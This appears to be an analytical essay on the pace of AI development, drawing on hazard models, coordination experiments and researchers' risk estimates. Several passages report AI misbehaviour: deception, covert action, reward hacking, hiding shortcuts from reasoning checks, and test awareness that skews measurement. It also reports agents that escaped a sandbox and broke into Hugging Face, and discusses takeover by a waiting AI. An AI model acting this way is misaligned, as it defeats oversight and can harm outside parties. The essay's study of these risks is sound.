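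METR guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't properly check this guess because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

The published data points are consistent with both a jump and a change of slope. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that public models alone could suggest a single jump at the release of Anthropic's Mythos model, with no other change of pace, but he thinks the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models rule that out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep also fits well.

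A jump equal to six months of progress takes six months of preparation time from safety researchers once. If the pace of progress instead becomes 1.9 times as fast, every later year brings almost 23 months of progress at the old pace, so a safety team working at its old speed has only a little over half as long at each level of capability.

A doubled pace probably requires a much larger change inside the company. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works this out in three steps:

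- Capability grows through both computing power and better methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods have to improve about two to three times as fast for the total to double its pace.
- Better methods come from researchers' labour and from computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to become more productive by the square of that figure, or four to nine times.
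- Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the requirement to perhaps ten times.

Cotra calls the last figure very uncertain, though Anthropic employees informally report a speed-up of about twelve times. If she is roughly right, the slope of the capability trend has only doubled while researchers have become ten times faster.

METR's report moved forecasts abruptly. In the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from the report that AI speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% even in their most aggressive model. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of anyone on the team, had put a 50% chance on a superhuman AI researcher arriving before 2029. A company with such a system would rather rely on it alone than on the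 best human researchers without AI. The whole team now thinks one will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance for 2027 somewhat below 50% and thinks some people are overreacting to a few points on a graph. He also says forecasters should have made a large part of this revision to their forecasts months ago, given what the companies had been saying. The forecasts jumped because METR published its findings on a single day, but the acceleration had been under way for about a year. Gradual progress inside a company can seem like a series of shocks to people who see only published models and reports.

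### Failure rates are less regular

Misbehaviour has followed no comparable trend, largely because developers train against the failures they can measure. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the share of responses showing deception in conversations typical of ordinary use fell from 4.8% for its earlier model o3 to 2.1% for GPT-5. In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. Extrapolating from the earlier improvement would not have predicted this setback. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra two months later.

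One training method can change a model's failure rate more than a new generation of models does. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research trained o3 to reason about written rules against deception, and the share of tests in which it acted covertly fell from 13% to 0.4%.

Rates of reward hacking also vary with the task. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the work. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR found o3 doing this in 0.7% of attempts on one set of tasks and 30.4% on another. A measured trend in reward hacking could therefore reverse if testers changed the mix of tasks.

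Training can also hide a failure from the people measuring it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, 2026) describes a training run that accidentally penalised a model for writing about shortcuts in its reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, which would have looked like a large improvement to developers who checked only the written reasoning. But the share of cases in which the model took a shortcut without mentioning it rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

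Models' awareness of being tested seems to grow more steadily. Chaudhary and colleagues, in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025), looked for internal signs of this awareness in 15 models of very different sizes and found that it increased smoothly with size. This increase makes measurements of other failures harder to compare across model generations.

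Suppose a model never deceives its users when it recognises a test, but does so in 4% of other cases. If it recognises half of all tests, its measured rate of deception is 2%. If its successor recognises 90% of them, the measured rate falls to 0.4%, although the successor behaves no better outside tests. The anti-scheming study found some evidence of this problem. Its training made models more likely to mention that they were being tested, and models that believed this acted covertly less often. Some of the fall from 13% to 0.4% may therefore have come from better recognition of tests.

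### Warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion

Smaller failures came before a larger one in 2026. In July, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models and data. OpenAI's technical report describes two earlier failures involving Artifactory, an internal software store. In May, agents had used it to communicate with one another in ways nobody intended. In early July, agents compromised it and caused an outage. Later that month, agents exploited a separate, previously unknown flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet.

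The sequence supports Barak's expectation that harms will grow larger before any of them is catastrophic. It also shows that a warning achieves little if people don't fix what it reveals in time. The first sign came about two months before the intrusion, and the second came within weeks of it. An unreleased research model drove most of the activity, so nobody outside the company could have acted on the warnings until the intrusion.

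The agents also had no apparent reason to hold back. In *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward says the agent cheated at the task it was given rather than going rogue. Agents that use whatever helps them finish a test will produce visible failures as soon as they are able to. An AI that was biding its time might produce none, so the incident is better evidence about reckless systems than about ones that wait.

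### How quickly safety work advances

The strongest results on the pace of safety research concern failures that are already defined and measurable. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, describes AI agents working as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten such failures, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

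If results like these carried over to the most capable models, a month of preparation could soon produce far more safety work than it does now. But the agents could repeatedly test methods against a score, and nobody has a reliable score for whether a capable model hides its goals. Small models are also less able to hide anything, so success with them is weak evidence about the hardest cases.

AI is worse at deciding which safety research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models could pick the better safety proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. With so few pairs, 60% is only about two standard errors above guessing. *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (Sarah Wang, November) repeated the test with newer models, and two scored near chance and one below it.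 There is no sign yet that this kind of judgement improves as time horizons lengthen.

A gap of this sort could shrink the useful part of preparation time. Suppose AI makes capability research twice as fast. It also makes half of safety research ten times as fast, but the other half needs human judgement and stays at its old speed. If the two halves must be done in sequence, a safety project that used to take 12 months now takes 6.6. That is only about 1.8 times as fast, so safety research falls slightly behind capability research. Making the automated half another ten times faster would only cut the total to about 6.1 months.

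### A smooth trend can hide a steep rise in danger

None of these measurements is a measurement of existential risk. To see how far the two can differ, suppose that a takeover attempt needs the equivalent of 1,000 hours of skilled work without a fatal mistake, and that an AI's chance of making one is the same in every hour. An AI with a time horizon of H hours then succeeds with probability 2^(−1000/H). If H starts at 27 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, the chance changes as follows:

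| Months from the start | Time horizon | Chance that an attempt succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 hours | less than one in a billion |
| 7 | 108 hours | 0.2% |
| 11 | 216 hours | 4% |
| 14 | 432 hours | 20% |
| 18 | 864 hours | 45% |

On METR's logarithmic chart, this would be a straight line throughout, but the chance of a successful takeover would stay negligible for six months and then climb from 0.2% to 45% in about eleven months. If an attempt needed 10,000 hours instead, the same climb would come a year later. Nobody knows how many hours an attempt would need, and the trend in ability isn't enough to work it out.

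The calculation covers what an AI could do if it tried, and it assumes that people's defences stay fixed. If defences improved fast enough to double the work an attempt requires every 3.6 months, the chance of success would not rise, even though the time horizon would keep growing at the same rate.

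## If nobody knows where the threshold lies, does going slower help?

In the simplest model of an unknown threshold, going slower does not lower the risk. Disaster follows immediately when AI reaches some level of capability, and nobody knows which level. This is a transition risk, because whether developers cross the threshold depends on how far they go. Their pace affects only when they cross it.

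For developers at capability A₀ who have not crossed it yet, the chance that advancing to A₁ will do so is:

(F(A₁) − F(A₀)) / (1 − F(A₀))

F(A) is the probability they gave at the outset to the threshold lying at or below A. Time does not appear in the formula.

### A threshold at one of ten levels

Economists have developed this kind of hazard model mostly for climate change. *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2012) assumes that some unknown temperature sets off an irreversible change, such as a large release of methane. In the model, every temperature between the highest reached so far and an upper limit is equally likely to be the trigger. As the world warms without incident, people learn that the temperatures already reached are safe, and each remaining temperature becomes more likely to be the trigger.

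The same reasoning works for AI if the threshold is equally likely to be at any of ten levels of capability:

| Safe steps so far | Chance that the next step crosses | Chance of crossing by then, judged from the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 11% | 20% |
| 4 | 17% | 50% |
| 6 | 25% | 70% |
| 8 | 50% | 90% |
| 9 | 100% | 100% |

Each safe step makes the next one more dangerous, because it brings developers closer to a threshold that is certainly somewhere ahead. Under the 1/(n + 2) rule, the opposite happens, and each success of an alignment method makes the next failure less likely. That rule concerns a different unknown, how often the method fails, and each success is evidence that it fails rarely.

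There may be no threshold. If there is a 50% chance that none of the ten levels is dangerous, the first step carries a 5% risk and the tenth, after nine safe ones, about 9%. Over the same nine steps, the probability that a threshold exists falls from 50% to about 9%. Developers could therefore become steadily more confident that no threshold exists while each new step became riskier.

The choice of scale also matters, and AI capability has no natural unit like degrees of warming. METR's time horizon, for example, has reached 27 hours. Suppose the threshold lies somewhere within the next ten doublings. If each doubling is equally likely to contain it, the next one has a 10% chance of crossing it. If each additional hour is equally likely instead, that chance falls to about 0.1%, and the last doubling has a 50% chance. Someone who claims to know nothing about where the threshold lies still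 has to choose between these assumptions.

In this model, the way to lower the risk is to stop sooner. Lemoine and Traeger calculate the carbon tax that best balances the costs and benefits of emissions. Without tipping points, warming peaks at 3.3°C under the best policy. When a severe tipping point is possible, the best policy lowers that peak to as little as 2.8°C. Under their starting assumptions, this reduces the chance of ever crossing the threshold from about 73% to 58%. The tax also slows warming, but the entire reduction comes from the lower peak.

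### Harm that appears late

The model so far assumes that everyone notices a crossing immediately. *Catastrophes, delays, and learning* (Liski and Salanié, 2026) drops that assumption. It compares the problem to skating on thinning ice. Once the ice first cracks, it is certain to break, but the skater can still turn back towards the shore before it does. In the paper's model, nobody sees the crossing, only the catastrophe, which comes after a random delay.

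People who have come to no harm therefore can't be sure that they are safe. Liski and Salanié use the term "legacy of the past" for the probability that past actions have already triggered a catastrophe. This probability depends on how quickly people reached their current position.

Suppose that developers have climbed five of the ten levels without harm, and that disaster strikes an average of two years after they cross the threshold. If they climbed one level a month, there is a 48% chance that they have crossed it. If they climbed one level a year, the chance is 32%, because most disasters set off by the early steps would have struck by now. Developers who climbed one level a month and then waited four years without a disaster could lower their estimate from 48% to 11%.

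Both groups had a 50% chance of crossing the threshold by the fifth level, so the slow climbers were no safer when they set out. But more of their disasters would already have happened, so surviving tells them more about whether they have crossed it. *Acting in the Darkness* (Guillouet and Martimort, 2026) finds the same effect in a model where crossing the threshold raises the yearly chance of catastrophe from zero to some constant. Survival is good evidence that the threshold is still ahead if most of the advance was long ago, but almost no evidence if it was recent.

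The information is useful if people can act on it. Liski and Salanié allow them to reduce the harm by retreating before it arrives, as the skater does. When retreat would achieve little, the best policy is to keep advancing until the gain from going slightly further, g, satisfies:

g = k · [(1 − π) · λ · D + π · D′]

Here π is the probability that the catastrophe is already on its way. The first term in the brackets is the expected harm from triggering it now, where λ is the chance of triggering it per unit of advance, if it has not been triggered yet, and D is the damage. The second term is the harm from making a catastrophe worse, where D′ is the extra damage from being slightly further along when it strikes. The factor k is below 1 because this harm comes later.

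If D′ is small, a higher π is a reason to go further, because people who think they are probably doomed may as well enjoy the benefits while they can. Liski and Salanié call this fatalism. It applies only to someone who values those benefits. Someone whose sole aim was to lower existential risk would still refuse to advance, because the threshold might still be ahead.

When retreat reduces the damage a lot, the best policy can be to pull back, wait, and later return to the old level or go beyond it. As time passes without a catastrophe, π falls and the reason for caution weakens. This justifies a temporary pause even if nobody does safety research during it.

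For AI, that argument depends on what causes the delay. If thieves have copied a dangerous model and need a year or two to do something terrible with it, waiting would show whether the danger was real, and withdrawing the systems they could exploit might limit the damage. But an AI that is waiting until it is strong enough to take over would stay quiet throughout a pause in capability, so a quiet pause would not show that it was safe. Liski and Salanié assume that the delay does not depend on how far people have advanced, which excludes the case of the waiting AI.

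### How slowness can still help

A slower pace lowers the risk if it changes something besides the date of the crossing. The most familiar possibility is that preparation makes the crossing more survivable. Suppose that crossing the threshold would at first be fatal with probability 80%, and that each year of safety work removes a tenth of the remaining danger. Developers who climb all ten levels are certain to cross the threshold somewhere. Their overall chance of catastrophe is 76% if they climb one level a month and 47% if they climb one level a year. If survival depended on safety work meeting a strict standard, this gain would be concentrated in a few years.

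Tests can also reveal the threshold before anyone crosses it, but they take time, so their usefulness depends on how fast developers advance. If it takes three months to find out whether the next level is dangerous, developers who advance one level a month will be three levels further on when they get the result. Those who advance one level a year will have the result nine months before they need it. If the test detects the danger 60% of the time and developers heed the warning, the chance of crossing the threshold falls from 100% to 40% for the slower developers and hardly changes for the faster ones.

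Going slower helps only if some test can warn of the threshold before it is crossed. In Lemoine and Traeger's model, people learn about the threshold only by moving toward it, and they learn only that the levels they have already reached were safe, so going slower would not teach them anything more.

The third benefit is a shorter stopping distance, meaning how far capability advances between a decision to stop and the actual stop. The climate has a long stopping distance. Lemoine and Traeger point out that temperature responds to carbon dioxide with a lag, so it can cross a threshold even after the concentration stops rising. Without the lag, their best policy would hold the temperature for most of a century at the highest level known to be safe, but the lag makes this impractical.

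Stopping AI development would also take time. Companies need to agree to stop, governments need to check that they have, and models already in training may be close to completion. If this takes three months and time horizons double every 3.6 months, they will grow by another 78% before development stops. At half the pace, they will grow by 33%. A developer who detects a threshold at a time horizon 50% longer than the current one could stop in time only at the slower pace.

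### The car in the fog and the car at the cliff

Häggström argues that slowing down is not enough. He imagines a car going 90 km/h somewhere near the Grand Canyon, in fog so thick that the driver can barely see. When Amodei first called for pacing, Häggström compared the proposal to slowing to 50 km/h and answered, "You need to stop the car!" After Amodei's second essay, he changed the 50 km/h to 85 km/h.

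The revision was a response to Anthropic's experimental promise to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. Häggström calculates that if AI can take over after six more generations, and nothing else changes during the waits, the promise delays catastrophe by 84 days without preventing it, exactly as in the hazard model.

In this image, driving slowly can't help in any other way. The fall into the canyon is fatal at any speed, so preparation is useless. The driver can't see the edge coming, so a shorter stopping distance makes no difference.

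How much that last point matters depends on how thick the fog is. With a one-second reaction time and firm braking on a dry road, a car needs about 70 metres to stop from 90 km/h, 63 metres from 85 and 28 metres from 50. A driver who can see 40 metres ahead can therefore stop in time from 50 km/h, but not from 85 or 90. If visibility is half a metre, all of these speeds are reckless. Häggström is right about the fog he describes, and also right that slowing down a little may achieve nothing when slowing down more would be enough.

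It is harder to say whether AI developers can see 40 metres ahead or half a metre. The smaller failures before the Hugging Face intrusion suggest that some dangers are visible in advance, but models that recognise tests make dangers harder to see. A driver who parks in the fog and waits learns nothing about where the canyon is. Similarly, a pause in AI development lowers the eventual risk if people use it to look for the threshold or get better at detecting it, or if development never resumes.

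Westover (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, imagines a different driver, who can see the cliff and plans to brake only when close to it. Westover objects that the brakes may be weaker than the driver expects. A driver at 90 km/h who expects to need 70 metres to stop might start braking 80 metres from the edge. If the brakes are half as strong as expected, the car needs 114 metres and goes over. At 50 km/h, it would need about 41 metres even with the weaker brakes.

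This is a better argument for going slower than uncertainty about the threshold's location, because it works even if everyone knows where the threshold lies. It requires only some doubt about how quickly AI development can stop, and that doubt is reasonable because nobody has ever tried to stop it. The argument is weaker if slowing down early uses up a lead that developers would need later, as in Bostrom's model, where the most valuable pause comes late.

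Westover also thinks that being able to stop depends on other people. A company's promise to stop once the situation becomes dangerous is hard to believe, but a company that slows down now, despite the disadvantages, shows that it is serious. If everyone waits until the last moment, there may be too little time to reach an international agreement.

### Can rivals agree to stop?

Amodei wants much more capable models to be subject to an initial waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a public agency could extend. Häggström points out that Amodei is unwilling to adopt the longer wait unless competitors do the same, and thinks that anyone on course to destroy the world should delay doing so unconditionally. But if a rival would cross the threshold at about the same time anyway, one company's restraint does little to reduce the risk, which then depends mainly on whether rivals can stop together.

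Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, argues that whether countries cooperate to avoid a catastrophe depends on how well they know where the threshold is. Cutting emissions is usually a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by continuing to pollute, whatever the others do, even though all would be better off if all cut back. A known threshold can turn it into a coordination game, in which each country wants to do its part as long as the others do theirs. If the others have cut almost enough to avoid catastrophe, the last country has a strong reason to cut too, because its contribution decides whether the threshold is crossed. In Barrett's account, the threat of catastrophe then enforces the agreement.

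This works only if each country would lose much more from a catastrophe than from avoiding it. Countries also need to talk to each other. In an earlier experiment by Milinski and colleagues, six players had to raise a known total of €120 over ten rounds or face a 90% chance of losing whatever money they had left. Only five of ten groups succeeded. Barrett attributes the failures mainly to a rule against communicating.

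If the threshold is uncertain, no single contribution is decisive. Each lowers the probability of catastrophe a little for everyone, but only the country making it bears the burden, so the problem usually becomes a prisoner's dilemma again. Averaging over possible thresholds smooths an expert's risk curve, and it also removes the sharp penalty that would have held an agreement together.

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested this on 400 students in groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to ten poker chips that cost €0.10 each and up to ten that cost €1 each. Every chip contributed paid each member of the group €0.05. If the group fell short of the threshold, every member lost €15. Before deciding, the students proposed a target for the group and pledged an amount, but neither was binding.

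Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be did not reduce cooperation. When everyone knew that the threshold was 150 chips, eight of the ten groups reached it. In each of the other two, one student contributed far less than promised. When the threshold was still 150 but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten groups reached it.

Cooperation collapsed when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips. Twenty groups played under this uncertainty, ten with a known loss and ten with an uncertain one. In 16 of them, catastrophe was certain before a computerised wheel picked the threshold. In the other four, it was at least 80% likely, and it happened in all four. Groups with an uncertain threshold proposed higher targets than groups that knew the threshold, but contributed about half as much. About 80% of their members gave less than they had pledged, compared with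 2% when the threshold was known.

The incentives explain why. With a range of 100 chips, each expensive chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. That reduction is worth €0.15 to the student who pays €1 for the chip, and every chip also returns €0.05, so the student gets back €0.20. The whole group gets ten times as much, €2, so everyone would gain if everyone contributed.

If the range is narrow enough, however, a chip is worth its price even to a selfish student. An expensive chip costs €0.95 after its €0.05 return, so it pays for itself when 15 divided by the width of the range is at least 0.95. The dividing line is a range of 15.8 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, ran three more versions of the game close to this line and compared them with two from the earlier experiment.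 Ten groups of ten played each version:

| Possible thresholds | Chips that guarantee safety | Average contributed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 150 | 150.9 | 8 groups avoided catastrophe |
| 145 to 155 | 155 | 153.5 | 4 groups were certain to avoid it and 6 had a 30–80% chance |
| 140 to 160 | 160 | 117.4 | No group had any chance |
| 135 to 165 | 165 | 112.9 | No group had any chance |
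| 100 to 200 | 200 | 77.2 | 1 group had a 7% chance |

Widening the range from 10 chips to 20 was enough to destroy cooperation, and widening it further made little difference. The benefit of locating a threshold more precisely therefore comes fairly abruptly, once the range is narrow enough. Research that narrowed the range from 100 chips to 20 would have saved none of these groups, while narrowing it from 20 to 10 would have saved many. Barrett and Dannenberg add that early warnings of a tipping point may never come, may be false, or may arrive too late for anyone to do much.

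### A race without a threshold

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a level of care, s, between 0 and 1, and the winner's AI is safe with probability s. Equal increases in the winner's care therefore lower the chance of disaster by equal amounts, with no hidden threshold. But care also slows a team down. A team's score is its capability minus its care, and the highest score wins.

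Capabilities are drawn at random between 0 and μ, so a low μ means that a team can gain a lot by cutting corners. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing. At 0, it doesn't care who builds a safe AI. At 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If none of the n teams knows how capable it or anyone else is, each chooses care of μ/(e·n), up to a maximum of 1. With μ set to 1, the formulas for three states of knowledge give these chances of disaster:

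| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Teams can therefore still race even if risk falls smoothly as care increases. They know that a little more care would make the world a little safer, but they still cut care because each weighs its own extra risk against its chance of winning. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity between teams by sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims or merging projects. In the table, merging five hostile teams into two lowers the risk by 16 to 30 percentage points.

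Most surprisingly, Armstrong and colleagues find that the race is more dangerous when teams know more about capabilities than when they know nothing. In Barrett's model, knowing more about the threshold helps rivals cooperate. Both can be true because the teams are learning different things. A published estimate of where AI becomes dangerous could support an agreement, while a published ranking showing two companies nearly tied could tempt both to take risks. Tests of AI models often supply both kinds of information. But Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can prevent rivals from building the trust that an agreement needs.

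### How far the laboratory results carry over

Barrett and Dannenberg did not tell the students that the game was about climate change, and think the results apply wherever people must act together to avoid a dangerous threshold. AI differs from the game in several important ways, some of them encouraging.

The students had only €15 at stake. The dividing line between success and failure is the loss divided by the net cost of a chip, so a loss of €150 would have moved it from 15.8 chips to 158. Even a range of 100 chips would then have been narrow enough for a selfish player to contribute in full if the others did. Every government and company would lose everything in an extinction, so restraint would be worthwhile for each of them even under much greater uncertainty. Barrett makes a similar point about theories in which the possible losses from climate change are unlimited, since every country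 would then want to do all it could, whatever the others did.

That helps only if the people in charge believe it. The students all accepted the same range of thresholds because the experimenters told them what it was. AI developers disagree about whether there is a threshold at all, and a company that puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% will see far less reason to hold back than one that puts it at 30%. Developers may also expect an enormous prize for winning the race, as in *Racing to the Precipice*. The students could save money by contributing less, but there was no prize for getting ahead of the others.

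AI developers also can't compensate for one another as easily as the students in the experiment could. Nine generous students could cover for a tenth who gave nothing, but if one developer crosses a capability threshold, the others can't undo that by holding back. This makes an agreement on AI more fragile than the laboratory results suggest, and even in the laboratory, two groups that knew the threshold failed because of a single member.

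On the other hand, the students made one simultaneous decision and never met again. The few companies and governments that control the most advanced AI can observe one another for months and respond to what they see. The students also had to contribute a large amount to escape a catastrophe that would otherwise happen, whereas AI developers who have not yet crossed the threshold can avoid catastrophe by going no further.

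Diekert (2015) studies a game of this second kind, in which players share an asset that breaks down if they push it past a threshold they may not know, and asks whether the threat of breakdown can help them coordinate. Rivals in that position can all identify the highest level reached so far without harm, and they could agree to stay there without settling where the danger begins. But harm may appear late, in which case they don't know that the present level is safe either.

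When fear of the threshold isn't enough, Barrett and Dannenberg recommend agreements that penalise countries for staying out. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restricted trade with countries that had not joined, so those countries lost more by staying out than they saved. An AI agreement could similarly limit non-members' access to advanced chips, which would give members a reason to comply even if they never agreed on where the threshold was.

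## How much do researchers think extra time would lower the risk?

Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI takeover at the research organisation Redwood Research, describes five plans in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), each suited to a different level of political will. He puts the chance of AI takeover at 7% under the most ambitious plan, which allows about ten years for safety work, and at 75% under the last, in which hardly anyone tries to prevent it.

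### From ten years of safety work to almost none

| Plan | Who makes it possible | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments cooperating closely across borders | About ten years, with a slow and controlled advance |
| B | The US government | One to three years |
| C | The leading AI company, using its own lead | Two to nine months |
| D | A small team in a company with little interest in the problem | No set lead, and limited computing power |
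| E | Almost nobody | Almost none |

The shorter plans are less ambitious. Under Plan C, the company uses its few months to make AI systems trustworthy enough to take over the safety work, then hands it to them quickly, even if the handoff is "janky". Plan D's team hopes for a handoff that is at least plausibly safe. These plans need less preparation than a developer would need to understand alignment before continuing, but everything after the handoff depends on AI systems that people had only months to check.

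The estimated risk falls by 68 percentage points between Plan E and Plan A. Spread evenly over ten years, that is about 0.57 points a month, or 6.8 points a year, nearly seven times McAleese's figure of one point a year. But the two estimates are also consistent with other curves. If the risk fell by the same percentage each year, it would fall by about 21% a year, dropping 1.5 points in the first month and 0.14 in the last. If safety required exactly nine years of work, the risk would not change until the ninth year.

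Time also doesn't account for the whole 68-point difference. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, says that safe development depends on how quickly people learn to make new capabilities safe, how well they can judge the danger, and whether they can hold back when necessary. Governments able to enforce ten years of restraint could probably also pay for research and send inspectors into companies. Ten years with Plan E's level of effort might leave the risk close to 75%. Plans D and E could even allow the same amount of time and differ only in whether a small team uses it. If effort accounted for half of the difference, each extra month would lower the risk by about 0.28 points.

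A world where governments agreed to Plan A might also differ in other ways. Governments might cooperate that closely only after AI systems had misbehaved badly in public, which could mean that alignment was harder than people had hoped, or that misaligned systems were bad at hiding and therefore easier to study. So we can't infer from comparing Plans A and E what would happen if Plan E simply had ten more years.

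Despite Plan A's low risk, Greenblatt thinks most effort should go into improving and bringing about Plans C and D, because political will may be hard to create. Plans C and D depend heavily on the staff and leaders of AI companies. As a hypothetical example, a campaign with a 1% chance of turning Plan E into Plan A would lower the expected risk by 0.68 points. A project inside a company with a 10% chance of lowering the risk by 15 points would lower it by 1.5 points, more than twice as much.

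### A year or two, or many years

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models then could not act as coherent agents or deceive people in any significant way. He compares using them to study alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models can teach researchers a great deal about how to build AI well and how it goes wrong.

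In Amodei's view, extra time would have lowered the risk little three years ago but would lower it a lot now. A pause in 2023 would have delayed every later model too, so researchers would have had more months with weak models but no more with models like today's. That supports his view for experiments on models, but the argument doesn't apply to work that never needed strong models, such as training safety researchers, protecting data centres or drafting laws.

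Amodei became convinced that more caution was necessary because of two recent developments. AI had advanced much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and the agents in the Hugging Face intrusion had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He worries that within six to twelve months a more capable but no better aligned swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. A fairly short delay can look very valuable to someone who thinks so little time is left. If the critical level of capability were nine months away, one extra year would more than double the remaining time, and two would nearly quadruple it.

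In his November essay, Amodei argues that the chance of disaster from AI depends on how carefully developers train and test their systems, and that the right choices can make it "very small". Lifland replies that making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown. He doesn't think people are a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even if AI does much of the research. The United States' lead over China is much shorter than the slowdown he thinks is needed, so he expects that a long enough slowdown would need international agreement. Lifland infers from the essay's limited discussion of international coordination that Amodei thinks an American slowdown would be enough, but acknowledges that Amodei never explicitly says so.

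Amodei's claim about a year or two and Lifland's claim about many years can both be true, because a great reduction may still leave a large risk. These are illustrative risks after different amounts of extra time:

| How the risk responds to time | Now | 1 year | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by 18% a year | 50% | 41% | 34% | 18% | 7% |
| Falls by 63% a year | 50% | 18% | 7% | 0.3% | under 0.01% |
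| Unknown requirement, one year already in hand | 67% | 57% | 51% | 41% | 32% |

The last row assumes that the time required is log-uniform between 0.1 and 100 years and that having less than that makes catastrophe certain. In the first row, two extra years remove about a third of the risk, but reducing it to 1% takes nearly twenty. In the second row, four years are enough to reach 1%. Cutting the risk from 50% to 1% in two years would require safety work to remove 86% of the remaining risk each year.

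Much of the dispute is therefore about how fast safety work can go. The automated researchers at Anthropic made quick progress on failures they could measure, which gives some support to the faster rates. But models judge safety proposals poorly, which is a reason not to assume the same speed for the rest of the problem. Lifland's position seems better supported for now, because "very small" is a demanding standard and nobody has shown that researchers can detect hidden goals in a capable model, let alone remove them.

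Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, describes Amodei as believing that running a company very well, with moderate caution, can make the risk acceptable, and complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Mowshowitz agrees that developers' mistakes can make the risk much worse and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he doubts that this will still be enough for superintelligence. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he says he hasn't seen any plan likely to make superintelligence go well if somebody builds it in 2027. He also wants plans to have a fallback in case it takes longer, since a team that stakes everything on 2027 could be unprepared for 2029.

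The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote it, says in Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "many, many years, maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. The United States and China would verify each other's slowdown while several companies in several countries continued to advance slowly.

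The ten years would serve other purposes besides alignment. According to Rodriguez and Cox, who summarised an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo for the 80,000 Hours podcast, the slowdown would also give people time to spread the benefits of AI and prevent a few companies or countries from gaining unprecedented power. Axios also lists concerns about mass job loss and governments' lack of time to work out policies. A government that was sure it had solved alignment after four years might therefore still have reasons to continue the slowdown. *AI 2040* is also a recommendation rather than a forecast, so its date reflects a preferred length of delay, not a calculation of how long alignment will take.

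One commenter objected that *AI 2040* needs political leaders to accept the AI safety community's view of superintelligence by about 2028. But there has also been preparation for a shorter period. *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* explains that the rough technical plan accompanying the scenario is for a responsible company under Plan C, with a lead of months. Someone who thinks a decade is necessary can still work on making nine months go as well as possible.

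### Stopping until a condition is met

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, want governments to agree to halt work on superintelligence until people can build it safely, however long that takes. If current methods would fail on the first critical try, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect, a few more months of improving them would achieve little. On that view, a four-month delay is useful mainly as the start of a much longer one.

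A long halt has to survive changes of government, economic pressure and cheating. If it has a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it has a 60% chance of lasting ten years but only a 21% chance of lasting thirty. If alignment requires thirty years of work and partial progress is useless, the halt will probably end too soon to help. If every year of research lowers the risk, even a halt that collapses after ten years helps somewhat. MIRI's proposal is therefore easier to defend if alignment takes less time than a halt is likely to last, or if partial progress lowers the risk.

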